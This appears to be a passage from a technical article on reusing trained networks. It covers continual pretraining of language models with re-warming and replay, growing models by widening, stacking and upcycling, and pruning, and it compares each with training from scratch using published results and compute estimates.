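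Between such checks, the developer can pass a couple of thousand random examples through the network before each update and count the units that always output zero. The average size of the weights is also easy to track. A steady rise in either is a warning, but stable values don't prove that the network can still learn well. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made plasticity loss worse without a matching change in these measures.

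A remedy for the disadvantage of warm-starting should help the warm-started network more than the fresh one. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), ordinary dropout helped both about equally. A ResNet trained first on 10% of the data gained 10.9 points, and the from-scratch network gained 10.1.

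## Updating a language model with new text

Memorisation is less of a concern when updating a language model than when updating an image classifier. The main difficulties are that the learning rate has fallen too low and that the model forgets old text. To address both, the standard procedure is to choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), keep or reset the optimizer's state, raise the learning rate again (re-warming) before decaying it, and mix old text into the new training data (replay).

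Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) ran the reference experiment in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They trained models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection from 2020. They then updated both on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, and separately updated the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text. The control, here called the joint run, was trained from scratch on the old and new text combined.

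### Choosing the checkpoint

A developer can start from the finished model or, to avoid re-warming the learning rate, from a checkpoint saved before the rate decayed. Decaying the rate lowers the loss, so the earlier checkpoint has a higher loss, and the update has to end with a decay.

*WSM* (2025) points out that extending a run whose learning rate has already decayed means returning to the state before the decay, so the tokens spent on the decay no longer contribute. Developers still do this in large updates. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek resumed DeepSeek-V2 from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them replay.

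Most people who download a model don't have this choice, because publishers usually release only the finished weights. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ask developers to also release the weights and optimizer state from before the decay. In their tests on a 150-million-parameter model, one continuous schedule used specialised data 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently as two separate schedules with a reset in between. The continuous runs also used a different schedule shape, so the reset may not explain the whole difference.

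### Keeping or resetting the optimizer state

AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. At four bytes per number, these averages would take about 69 gigabytes for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model. A developer who doesn't have the saved averages has to restart them from zero, so the first few steps are unreliable and the loss spikes sharply. In runs with a constant learning rate by Ibrahim and colleagues, the loss jumped at each reset and recovered almost immediately.

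Whether the optimizer state is kept or reset seems to matter little in a long update. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) found a negligible difference in accuracy between the two options in a 15-billion-parameter model. In a 2,500-step test in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), the run that kept its state did worse than the one that reset it. However, the run that kept its state also kept its old learning-rate schedule, while the other got a new one, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer state.

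### Re-warming the learning rate and decaying it again

The Pile models finished with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of their peak. Ibrahim and colleagues tried keeping that rate, raising it to the old peak and holding it there, and raising it to the peak before decaying it again over the whole update. Raising and then decaying the rate gave the lowest loss on the new text by a wide margin. Decay lowers the loss late in the update, and this drop doesn't occur when the rate is held at its peak. Keeping the rate low caused the least forgetting, but the model learned German worst.

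Re-warming also raises the loss by itself, even when the training data stays the same. When the smaller model moved to SlimPajama with the learning rate back at its old peak, its loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35. To find out how much of this came from the change of data, the researchers repeated the re-warming while continuing to train on the Pile. The loss still rose by 0.1, or by 0.2 with the peak doubled, and was slow to recover. A lower peak reduces forgetting, but the model also learns less from the new data.

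The length of the warm-up hardly matters. Warm-ups of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the update gave similar losses after 50 billion tokens, although the run with no warm-up had a temporary spike at the start. The choice of peak learning rate deserves more care. *Thomson* (2026) chose it with short pilot runs at each model size, which add to the cost of the update. It then lowered the rate in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, so the rate at step 40,000 is half the rate at step 10,000 regardless of the run's total length. Over the last 20% of the budget, the rate decayed linearly.

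Developers can't tell from the training loss alone whether an update has damaged a model. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) had an average loss of 0.88 at the end of its first phase. The developers then discarded the optimizer state, changed the data and re-warmed the learning rate over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second phase and was 0.98 at the end. The higher loss may reflect lasting harm, or the new data may be harder to predict. To measure forgetting, a developer needs to track the loss on a fixed sample of old text that the model doesn't train on.

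### Mixing in old text

If a fraction ρ of the tokens in an update is replay, the developer can either keep the update the same length and train on fewer new tokens, or keep all the new tokens and make the update 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. The second option makes the update 1.05 times as long for 5% replay, 1.33 times for 25% and 2 times for 50%.

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the length of the update fixed, so with 25% replay, the German update covered 150 billion German tokens and 50 billion from the Pile. The table shows the final losses of the 405-million-parameter model, which had a loss of 2.17 on the Pile before either update.

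| Replay | English update: old text | New text | Average | German update: old text | New text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | – | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
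| Joint run | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Adding the first 1% of old text to the training mix gives by far the best trade-off. In the German update, it cut the rise in loss on old text from 1.39 to 0.66 and raised the loss on German by only 0.01. Further increases help less and raise the loss on new text more. The right share of old text also depends on how different the new text is, since 5% was enough to come close to the joint run's average in English, while German needed 25%.

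### Half the compute, or the same compute

The 10-billion-parameter results are the most relevant to a developer with a large model.

| Model | Tokens in this run (billions) | Old text | New text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 300 | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Update, no replay | 300 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Update, 5% replay | 300 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Joint run | 600 | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

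By the usual formula, the update took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and the joint run 3.5 × 10²², so a developer who already had the Pile model saved half the compute. But training the Pile model took another 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Together, the base and the update used exactly as much compute as the joint run and ended with a slightly higher average loss, so a developer who had both datasets from the start would have gained nothing by training in two stages.

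For German, the update took 200 billion tokens, 40% of the joint run's 500 billion, and the full cost was again the same as the joint run's. If the developer had kept all 200 billion German tokens and added enough replay to make up 25% of the update, the update would have taken 267 billion tokens, or 53% of the joint run. The full cost would then have been 13% higher than the joint run's.

The average also hides a difference between old and new text. Compared with the joint run, the updated 10-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.02 lower on SlimPajama (the new text) but 0.07 higher on the Pile (the old text), so it gave the correct next token in the Pile about 7% less probability on (geometric) average. Its loss on the Pile was even slightly higher than before the update. Average benchmark accuracy was close, at 47.7 for the update and 48.0 for the joint run. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice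 test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25, the update scored 28.8 and the joint run 37.8. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models had too little training for this test to be informative, and they ran each experiment with only one seed.

The saving of one half also depends on the joint run having needed all 600 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a shorter joint run, so we can't tell how soon one would have reached the updated model's loss. For the 405-million-parameter model, the joint run did no better on either dataset than a 300-billion-token run on that dataset alone. This suggests the small model was near the limit of what it could learn, and that a shorter joint run might have done almost as well.

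### NVIDIA's recipe and its 9% gain

Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA started from a much more thoroughly trained model, with 15 billion parameters and already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They updated it on 300 billion more, nearly all from the original sources. The only new source was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers.

The recipe starts with a data mix close to the original but with more weight on high-quality text. The learning rate starts at 0.000045, where the original training ended, and falls along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that. When it reaches a fifth of its starting value, about 213 billion tokens into the run, the mix changes to include the questions and answers and more text on subjects where the model is weak.

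The average score on four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 56.1. The advertised 9% gain is relative to a different update, in which a model trained for another 300 billion tokens on the original data mix and scored 51.5. This 4.6-point difference measures the value of better data and a better schedule. Most of it came from one benchmark, school mathematics in three languages, where the difference was 11.4 points, compared with 1.0 to 4.2 points on the other three.

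The researchers did not train a new model from scratch for comparison. The update used less than 4% of the 8.3 trillion tokens that a new run would have needed, but that run could also have included the questions and answers near its end, and its score is unknown. Longer updates brought diminishing returns, with the recipe scoring 55.0 after 100 billion tokens and 56.8 after a trillion.

Parmar and colleagues also found that re-warming hurt. Their schedule without a warm-up scored 55.7, while three schedules with one scored between 54.8 and 55.1. This conflicts less with the Pile experiments than it seems to, because the highest learning rate they tried was only 1.5 times the final rate of the original training. The old peak, which they never tested, was ten times the final rate. Their model also had little unfamiliar text to learn. Starting from the low rate seems sensible for an update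 that mostly refines what the model has already learned, but a new language probably needs a higher one.

### Keeping the rate constant between releases

A developer who plans for updates from the start can use an infinite learning-rate schedule to avoid re-warming. It resembles a warmup-stable-decay schedule, except that the rate falls from its peak to a moderate level before the constant phase. For each release, the developer decays the rate only on a copy of the weights, then continues the main run at the constant rate for the next update.

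The decay on the copy is extra training, because the main run doesn't benefit from it. If an update has 100 billion new tokens and each release needs a 10-billion-token decay, the total rises by 10%. The LLM-jp-4 developers used this kind of branching and kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, a trial run of 100,000 steps with a 20,000-step decay reached a lower loss than a cosine schedule. *WSM* proposes averaging several checkpoints from the constant phase instead of decaying the rate.

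Ibrahim and colleagues tested infinite schedules only on the 405-million-parameter model and on three portions of the same dataset. The schedules did about as well as repeated cosine schedules, with almost no forgetting. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports a harder test in which a 570-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens each of English, program code and German, in that order. After the code stage, the infinite schedules gave a lower loss on English than the cosine schedule, but the model tended to learn code slightly less well with them. The table gives average accuracy on seven English benchmarks after the code stage.

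| Schedule | No replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.58 | 46.37 |
| Infinite, constant rate 0.0001 | 40.09 | 46.39 |
| Infinite, constant rate 0.0002 | 39.31 | 46.81 |

Replay added about 6 to 8 points, and the infinite schedule added at most 1.5. With replay, the schedule's advantage shrank to less than half a point, which could be noise. After the German stage, scores on German benchmarks were practically identical. An infinite schedule is therefore attractive mainly because the developer can stop, release or continue at any time without fixing the number of tokens in advance.

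A warmup-stable-decay schedule may not suit a model that has already finished a cosine schedule. When Parmar and colleagues updated such a model with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it scored 52.8, compared with 55.7 with a cosine schedule. They suspect that changing the type of schedule between training and updating is harmful.

### How much replay is worth its compute

The compute used for replay could instead go towards training a larger model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two options using models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each language. The table shows the average loss over all three languages at the end of training for two of the model sizes. Compute is per new token, relative to the smaller model without replay.

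| Parameters | Replay | Compute per new token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | None | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 560 million | 25% | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| 560 million | 50% | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| 1.1 billion | None | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| 1.1 billion | 25% | 2.62 | 2.29 |

A replay share of 25% is clearly worth the compute, since the smaller model trained with it beat one nearly twice its size trained without replay. The paper concludes from curves fitted across all the sizes that raising the share from 25% to 50% is a worse use of compute than training a larger model. That isn't true of the two sizes in the table, where the smaller model with 50% replay matched the larger one with 25% using about three quarters of the compute. The conclusion seems to hold only for larger models. A larger model takes more compute to run after training, which also favours replay.

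The same study tested Reptile, a method that keeps only a tenth of the change in the weights over every 500 batches. It added almost no compute, and with 25% replay it lowered the 560-million-parameter model's loss from 2.40 to 2.35.

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang trained a 150-million-parameter model on general web text, then on only 4 million tokens of specialised text (mathematics, code or instructions). Mixing general text into the second stage lowered the loss on the specialised text. In the domain that gained most, fine-tuning without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much specialised data to do as well. Replay also raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 4.5 points on web navigation and 2 points on questions in Basque. The researchers suggest that replay steadies the first few training steps and reduces overfitting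 to a small dataset.

Replay probably helps a model learn new text only when that text is scarce. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used updates of hundreds of billions of new tokens, replay slightly raised the loss on new text. Kotha and Liang also found that replay stopped helping when most of the specialised text had already appeared in the first stage of training.

A developer might get more from the same share of old examples by choosing them carefully. *When to Review* (2026) notes that uniform sampling can waste compute on examples the model still remembers, and proposes scheduling reviews of individual examples, as flashcard programs do for people.

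### Updating from recent web pages

Many updates only add recent information, which is a smaller change than adding a language. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They used either 6 billion tokens of high-quality educational text or 40 billion from a broader selection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller update used only 0.04% as many tokens as the original training, which used about 15 trillion.

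The test used questions drawn from daily news, scored from 0 to 1. Five of the six models improved on events after the original training data ended, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Five also improved on earlier events. Each model's average accuracy on thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its original value. The gains were generally smaller for models that had already trained on more tokens per parameter.

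The researchers didn't add old text as replay, but only about 30–40% of the web addresses in each crawl were new, and the rest were for pages that earlier crawls had already collected. The lack of severe forgetting therefore doesn't show that a developer can skip replay when the text is entirely new.

Many individual answers also changed even when the average stayed stable. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, updating OLMo 2 7B corrected 26.0% of its answers but turned 9.3% from right to wrong. Across all models and settings, the share of answers that became wrong was roughly 0.6 times the share corrected, plus 2.5 percentage points. An update that corrects 20% of answers would therefore probably make about 14.5% wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 points. For a product that people rely on for particular facts, those losses could matter more than the average.

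Using more compute, through either more data or more passes over it, improved results little. The larger dataset helped only one of the three models tested on it, and Gemma 3 1B did no better after seven passes over the smaller dataset than after one. Performance levelled off within the first third of training in the two models checked. Gemma 3 1B did best on recent facts at a learning rate of about 0.00003, but its scores on general benchmarks were still improving when the learning rate was ten times higher, so a developer has to decide whether recent facts or general performance matters more.

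Öncel and colleagues did not train a model from scratch for comparison, so their results show that an update that uses little compute can improve a model, but not that it matches retraining. TiC-LM, a benchmark built from ten years of web crawls, includes a comparison with training from scratch.

### When updates have matched retraining

| Experiment | Joint from-scratch run? | Result |
|---|---|---|
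| Ibrahim and colleagues, English to newer English | Yes | Average loss 0.02 higher with 5% replay, at both model sizes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, English to German | Yes, at 405 million parameters | Equal average loss with 25% replay |
| *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* | Yes | With 25% replay, the 560-million-parameter model had a higher loss on French and German; Reptile narrowed the gap |
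| *Beyond Cosine Decay*, language models | No | Compares schedules with each other |
| Parmar and colleagues | No | Compares updates with each other |
| Öncel and colleagues | No | Compares updated models with the originals |

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* reports different benchmark averages in its text and its results table, so these averages can't show whether its updated models matched the joint run.

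The clearest matches therefore come from one set of experiments. The new dataset was at least two thirds as large as the old one, the developer still had the old text for replay, and the learning rate went back to its original peak and decayed fully. The tokenizer and model size stayed the same, and each model had only one update. The matches were in loss averaged equally over old and new text, so a developer who cares mainly about the old text would have done better with the joint run.

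## Reusing a model of a different size

A developer who wants a different model size has to convert the old weights before continuing training. Widening, stacking and upcycling turn a trained network into a larger one, and pruning turns it into a smaller one.

### Widening: copy the units and divide their influence

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The incoming weights are 2 and 1, and the outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.4. For an input of 3, the hidden units output 6 and 3, and the network outputs 0.5 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8.

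To double the width, the developer copies each unit along with its incoming weight. The four units now output 6, 6, 3 and 3. With the old outgoing weights the network would output 3.6, so the developer halves them to 0.25, 0.25, −0.2 and −0.2. The output is then 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.8, as before. This works for any input, because the two copies of a unit together contribute what the original did.

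The same rule applies to networks with several hidden layers, and *μpscaling small models* states it in general form. Each weight is copied to every connection between the copies of its input unit and the copies of its output unit, then divided by the number of copies of the input unit. If both layers double in width, a weight of 0.8 becomes four weights of 0.4. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the number of weights and the compute per token.

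Exact copies of units make a network more expensive to train without adding ability. If the correct output was 2.8 and the loss is squared error, the gradient for the outgoing weight is −12 for both copies of the first unit, so they stay identical. *μpscaling small models* proves that, with suitably rescaled optimizer settings, such a network computes the same function as the small one at every step of training.

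Random noise breaks this symmetry, so the copies can learn different things. If the noise changes the two incoming weights from 2 and 2 to 2.01 and 1.99, the copies output 6.03 and 5.97, and their gradients become −12.06 and −11.94.

An enlarged network doesn't need to preserve the smaller one's output exactly. Mallik and colleagues filled the new positions with zeros and then applied shrink-and-perturb, again multiplying the old weights by 0.4 and adding noise. This changed the network's output, but the network recovered the small model's loss within a few steps. Their method also consistently did better than Net2Net, an older method that copies units and preserves the output, in language models of up to 610 million parameters.

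### Stacking: repeat the layers

Each layer of a transformer adds something to its input. Suppose layer A adds half of its input and layer B adds 1. An input of 2 becomes 3 after A and 4 after B. Stacking the network on itself gives the order A, B, A, B, so the 4 becomes 6 and then 7. Further training has to correct this change in the output.

The developer could preserve the model's output by setting the last matrices in the copied layers to zero, so that those layers add nothing at first. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tested stacking with and without this change on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Plain stacking was 49.1% faster than training from scratch and the output-preserving version was 46.6% faster, so preserving the output didn't help here either.

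The layers need some training before the developer stacks them. Stacking randomly initialized layers did about as well as ordinary training from scratch, but training the layers on one billion tokens first already gave a clear gain.

Developers can also drop some layers where the original and the copy join. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large mixture-of-experts model, describes removing the last m layers of the original and the first m of the copy. A 32-layer network with m = 4 then grows to 56 layers instead of 64. Developers can instead place a copy of each layer directly after the original layer (A, A, B, B), but *InfiX-V1* reports no clear gain from this.

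### Upcycling: copy a dense layer into several experts

A transformer layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To upcycle a dense model, the developer makes several copies of the feed-forward part, called experts, and adds a router with random weights to choose the experts for each token. The rest of the model stays the same.

Suppose the original feed-forward part outputs 1.8 for a token. The router picks two of four experts and gives them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the combined output is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.8. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) explains that the choice of experts makes no difference at the start because they are all identical.

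The converted model keeps the original's quality at the moment of conversion only if the shares add up to 1 for each token. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) mostly used a router in which each expert picks its own tokens, so some tokens reach several experts and others reach none. Its models therefore lost some quality at conversion and had to regain it.

Upcycling doesn't need noise because the router sends different tokens to different experts, so their gradients differ from the start. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise had almost no effect and a lot did harm.

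The new model has many more parameters, but its compute per token rises much less. By the parameter formulas in Liew and colleagues, converting every layer to eight experts, two of them active per token, makes the model 6.25 times as large and raises compute per token by a factor of 1.75. (Both figures leave out the embedding.)

### What growing a model saves

| Study | Change | Reported result | Is the small model's training counted? |
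|---|---|---|---|
| *Stacking Your Transformers* | Language model made four times as deep, to 7 billion parameters | Same loss with 35% less compute | Yes |
| *InfiX-V1* | Mixture-of-experts models made deeper once | Same loss with about 20% less compute | Yes |
| Komatsuzaki and colleagues | Dense language model upcycled | A from-scratch mixture-of-experts model needs about 120% of the dense model's compute to catch up | No |
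| Mallik and colleagues | Language models widened, to at most 1.2 billion parameters | Lower loss than from scratch after 20 tokens per parameter | No |

In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, the researchers trained a model with a quarter of the layers on 10 billion tokens, which took about as much compute as training the full model on 2.5 billion. They then stacked four copies of its layers to form the full model and continued training. Including the compute used to train the small model, the run needed the equivalent of 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that the from-scratch run reached at 300 billion. The reported speed-up of 54.6% is 300/194 − 1.

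The small model accounts for only about 1.3% of that total, so charging it hardly changes the result. It got far less training than a finished model of its size normally would. *Stacking Your Transformers* gives a fitted formula for the best number of tokens, d, before stacking:

log₁₀ d = 0.88 × log₁₀ N + 163.27/log₁₀ C − 5.74,

where N is the final number of parameters and C the total compute in FLOP. For 7 billion parameters and 1.26 × 10²² FLOP (300 billion tokens), this gives about 20 billion tokens. The fit used models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it is only a rough guide here. But it does suggest that a developer who plans to stack should do so early, rather than finish the small model first.

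The 35% saving is probably an overestimate. The researchers set a long cosine schedule and stopped when other work needed the computers, so they compared runs whose learning rates had not fully decayed. Kaddour and colleagues found that the advantage of stacking on T5 disappeared when they trained for 24 hours with a learning-rate schedule matched to that budget. Even in *Stacking Your Transformers*, the saving for a 410-million-parameter model fell from 35% at 400 billion tokens to 24% at 700 billion.

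The InfiX-V1 developers ran a fairer test, in which every measured run ended with a decay over the last 10% of its steps. They fitted the loss as 2.426 × C^−0.0597 for training from scratch and 2.394 × C^−0.0597 for models grown in depth. To reach the same loss, the grown model needs (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.80 times the compute. Because this 20% saving comes from a 1.3% difference in the coefficient, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the fit. If one coefficient were off by 0.5%, the saving would be 13% or 26%, depending on the direction of the error.

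InfiX-V1 grew in four steps to 209 billion parameters. Its developers report about eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as the next-best model. That figure compares models from different developers, with different data and architectures, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from growth.

Evidence on widening is mixed. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, copying units was 0.7% slower than training from scratch, and three other ways of widening were 14–18% slower. *μpscaling small models* found a saving for a widened GPT-2, even after counting the base model's training. One likely reason is that its researchers tuned the noise and learning rate for the widened network. Mixing 20% random weights into the copied units in *Stacking Your Transformers* also improved the widened model, but only slightly.

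*InfiX-V1* also reports better results from growing in depth than in width, in a direct comparison that started from the same mixture-of-experts model. Adding layers raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points over an ungrown model at equal compute. A modest widening, from 64 to 72 experts and from six to eight active per token, raised it by 0.7 points. The gap is large, although the two changes were not the same size.

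Whether upcycling saves compute depends heavily on whether the dense model's training is counted. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that an upcycled language model stayed ahead of a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch until each had used further compute equal to about 120% of the dense model's training compute. A developer who already has the dense model gains at any smaller budget. But if the developer has to train the dense model for this purpose, the upcycled model has used about 220% of that compute in total when the from-scratch model matches it with about 120%.

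Upcycling looks best when compared with training the dense model for longer. To gain one percentage point on an image test, a dense vision model needed 58% more training time, while the upcycled version needed 13% more.

*OLMoE* (2024) describes an open mixture-of-experts model whose developers decided against upcycling, which means building such a model from a trained dense one. They upcycled a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens, trained it on 610 billion more, and compared it with a model trained from scratch. They point out that upcycling ties the new model to the old one's design, including its initialisation, and that weights already well suited to a dense model may leave the experts little room to develop.

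### Pruning: half of an 8-billion-parameter model

A developer who wants a smaller model can remove parts of a large one and retrain the rest. Xu and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, tested whether this is better than training the small model from scratch. They trained a parent with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it by half, and retrained it on 50 billion new tokens. About 4.5 billion of the 8.0 billion parameters remained, because pruning by half doesn't halve every part of the model. Depth pruning, for example, removes half the layers but keeps the whole embedding.

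For each pruned network, they also trained a network with the same structure from random weights, once on the 50 billion retraining tokens and once on all 250 billion. They used short trials to choose each experiment's learning rate from five values, so the baseline is reasonably well tuned.

The methods differ in what they remove:

- Depth pruning removes whole layers. Minitron, a method from NVIDIA, takes out the block of consecutive layers whose loss does the least damage, here 16 of 32.
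- Width pruning makes the layers narrower. Minitron keeps the channels with the largest outputs, while FLAP looks at how much a channel's input varies and how large its weights are. Sheared LLaMA learns what to keep during training. It can also remove layers, but here it kept all 32.
- Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero. Wanda scores a weight by its size times the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with inputs around 0.2 scores 0.1, so it goes before a weight of 0.1 with inputs around 3, which scores 0.3. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

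Sparse pruning can remove weights anywhere ("unstructured") or exactly two in every group of four ("2:4"), a pattern some processors can exploit. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

| Method | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, retrained on 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
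| Minitron, width | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP, width | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA, width | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

When a pruned network and one trained from scratch both train on 50 billion tokens, the pruned network scores higher in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. The old weights help even when pruning badly damages the model. Minitron's width pruning left the network with a score of 33.5, about what guessing would give, but retraining raised it to 66.3.

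When the from-scratch run gets all 250 billion tokens, it beats both Minitron versions, about matches the 2:4 methods, and still trails unstructured pruning by about one point. The results roughly follow how coarse the pruning is, with training from scratch doing best against the coarsest methods. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra training tokens can replace what a model inherits through coarse pruning, but not what it inherits through fine pruning.

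Two results don't fit this pattern. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are coarse methods, but both beat the 250-billion-token run. More than three quarters of FLAP's lead comes from a single test, BoolQ. Many of the gaps are also small. The error that Xu and colleagues give for each test implies a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two averages, so a gap below roughly 1.2 points could be chance. Each result comes from only one training run.

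Another reason to doubt the sparse methods' lead is that their from-scratch baseline is a network with half its weights fixed at zero, in the pattern taken from the trained parent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are hard to train from random weights. A developer who wants a good model with 4.5 billion active weights could train a dense one instead. The dense network in the shape of Minitron's width-pruned model scored 67.5 after 250 billion tokens, only 0.6 below the best sparse model.

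The advantage of pruning over training from scratch shrinks with longer retraining. Depth pruning led a from-scratch run of equal length by 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens, 3.7 at 50 billion and 0.8 at 500 billion. Removing more of the parent model also reduces the advantage, but mainly for depth pruning. Its lead at 50 billion tokens disappeared when 81% of the parent was removed, which left only two layers. Width pruning at the same ratio kept all 32 layers and still led by 5.1 points.

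### Equal tokens are not equal compute

The 250-billion-token comparison looks even because both routes process the same number of tokens. But the pruning route processes 200 billion of them with a model almost twice as large. By the usual formula, the compute is:

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 6 × 8.0 billion × 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ |
| Retraining the pruned model | 6 × 4.5 billion × 50 billion | 1.35 × 10²¹ |
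| Pruning route in total | | 1.1 × 10²² |
| From scratch, 250 billion tokens | 6 × 4.5 billion × 250 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ |

The pruning route therefore used about 1.6 times as much compute as the from-scratch run, and the comparison at equal tokens still favoured pruning. With as much compute as the pruning route used, the from-scratch run could have processed about 406 billion tokens.

Xu and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch for exactly that long, but they trained some on 500 billion tokens, which takes about 23% more compute than the pruning route. The models with the depth-pruned shape and Minitron's width-pruned shape scored 67.3 and 68.5, which is 2.9 and 2.2 points above the pruned models of the same shapes. Those with the FLAP and Sheared LLaMA shapes scored 66.9 and 67.0, so the leads those pruning methods had at equal tokens disappeared. At equal compute, the FLAP-pruned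 model would probably be about level with the one trained from scratch, and the other three pruned models would probably be behind.

Measured in training time, the gap is slightly larger for depth pruning. It is smaller for width pruning because a narrower network doesn't speed up in proportion to its size. On Google's TPU processors, depth pruning made training 1.9 times as fast, and Minitron's width pruning made it 1.4 times as fast. At those speeds, the pruning route takes about 1.7 times as long as the 250-billion-token run with depth pruning and 1.3 times as long with width pruning.

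This correction doesn't apply to the sparse methods. Their networks ran no faster than the parent because the processors still multiplied by the zeros. Each token therefore took the same compute at every stage, so equal numbers of tokens meant equal compute. The developer gets a more accurate model, but training is no faster.

Pruning is the better choice, however, for a developer who can download a strong parent instead of training one. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, which has had far more training than their own parent. After Minitron's width pruning and 50 billion tokens of retraining, it scored 70.1, while the model of the same shape trained from scratch scored 68.5 after ten times as many tokens.

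The study also leaves out distillation, which Minitron normally uses during retraining and which might close the gap for coarse pruning. Running the parent as a teacher over the 50 billion tokens would take another 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 7% of the pruning route's total. The extra compute would be worthwhile if it raised accuracy by a point or two, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it would.

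### One parent, several sizes

Training an 8-billion-parameter model only to cut it in half is wasteful if the developer needs just the smaller model. It can be worthwhile if the developer wants a family of models, because every smaller model can be made from the same large one.

Suppose a developer wants models with 4.5, 3.1 and 2.0 billion parameters, three of the sizes that Xu and colleagues obtained by width pruning. Training each from scratch on 250 billion tokens takes 1.44 × 10²² FLOP. Training the parent on 200 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and retraining each pruned model on 50 billion tokens adds 2.9 × 10²¹ in all. The total is 1.25 × 10²² FLOP, 13% less than training from scratch. If the developer wanted only the two larger models, pruning would take 4% more compute than training them from scratch.

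The saving is much larger if the developer also wants to release the parent. Training all four models separately takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, while the pruning plan still takes 1.25 × 10²², just over half as much. These totals compare compute at equal tokens, not equal quality. The 4.5-billion-parameter model from Minitron's width pruning scored 1.2 points below its counterpart trained from scratch, and Xu and colleagues didn't run the 250-billion-token comparison for the smaller sizes.

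In an elastic model, the smaller networks sit inside the largest one and share its weights, and the developer trains them together instead of retraining each size separately. In the example, the separate retraining runs make up 23% of the pruning plan's compute, so merging them could reduce the plan's total compute by at most 23%. For a developer who already has the parent model, only the retraining compute remains, so the relative saving could be far larger.

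### Which operation suits which need

A developer who wants one large dense model and hasn't started training should consider stacking, which means training a small model briefly and then repeating its layers to make a deeper one. *Stacking Your Transformers* reports the best results from making the small model two to four times as deep, and better results from growing it in one step than from doubling it twice.

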